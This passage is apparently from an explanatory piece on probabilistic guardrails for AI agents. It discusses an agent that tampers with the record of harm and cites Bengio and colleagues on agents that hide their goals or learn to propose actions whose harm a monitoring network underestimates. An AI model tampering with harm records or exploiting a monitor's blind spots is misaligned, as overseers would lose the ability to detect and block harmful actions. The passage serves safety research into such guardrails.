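They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. The two agree until the first act of tampering, so the guardrail probably keeps both if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, for the same reason that model C keeps the valve shut.

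*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail of this kind for powerful AI agents, but leaves open whether it could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. Bengio and colleagues also note that in practice a neural network would have to estimate the probability of harm, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose harm the network underestimates.
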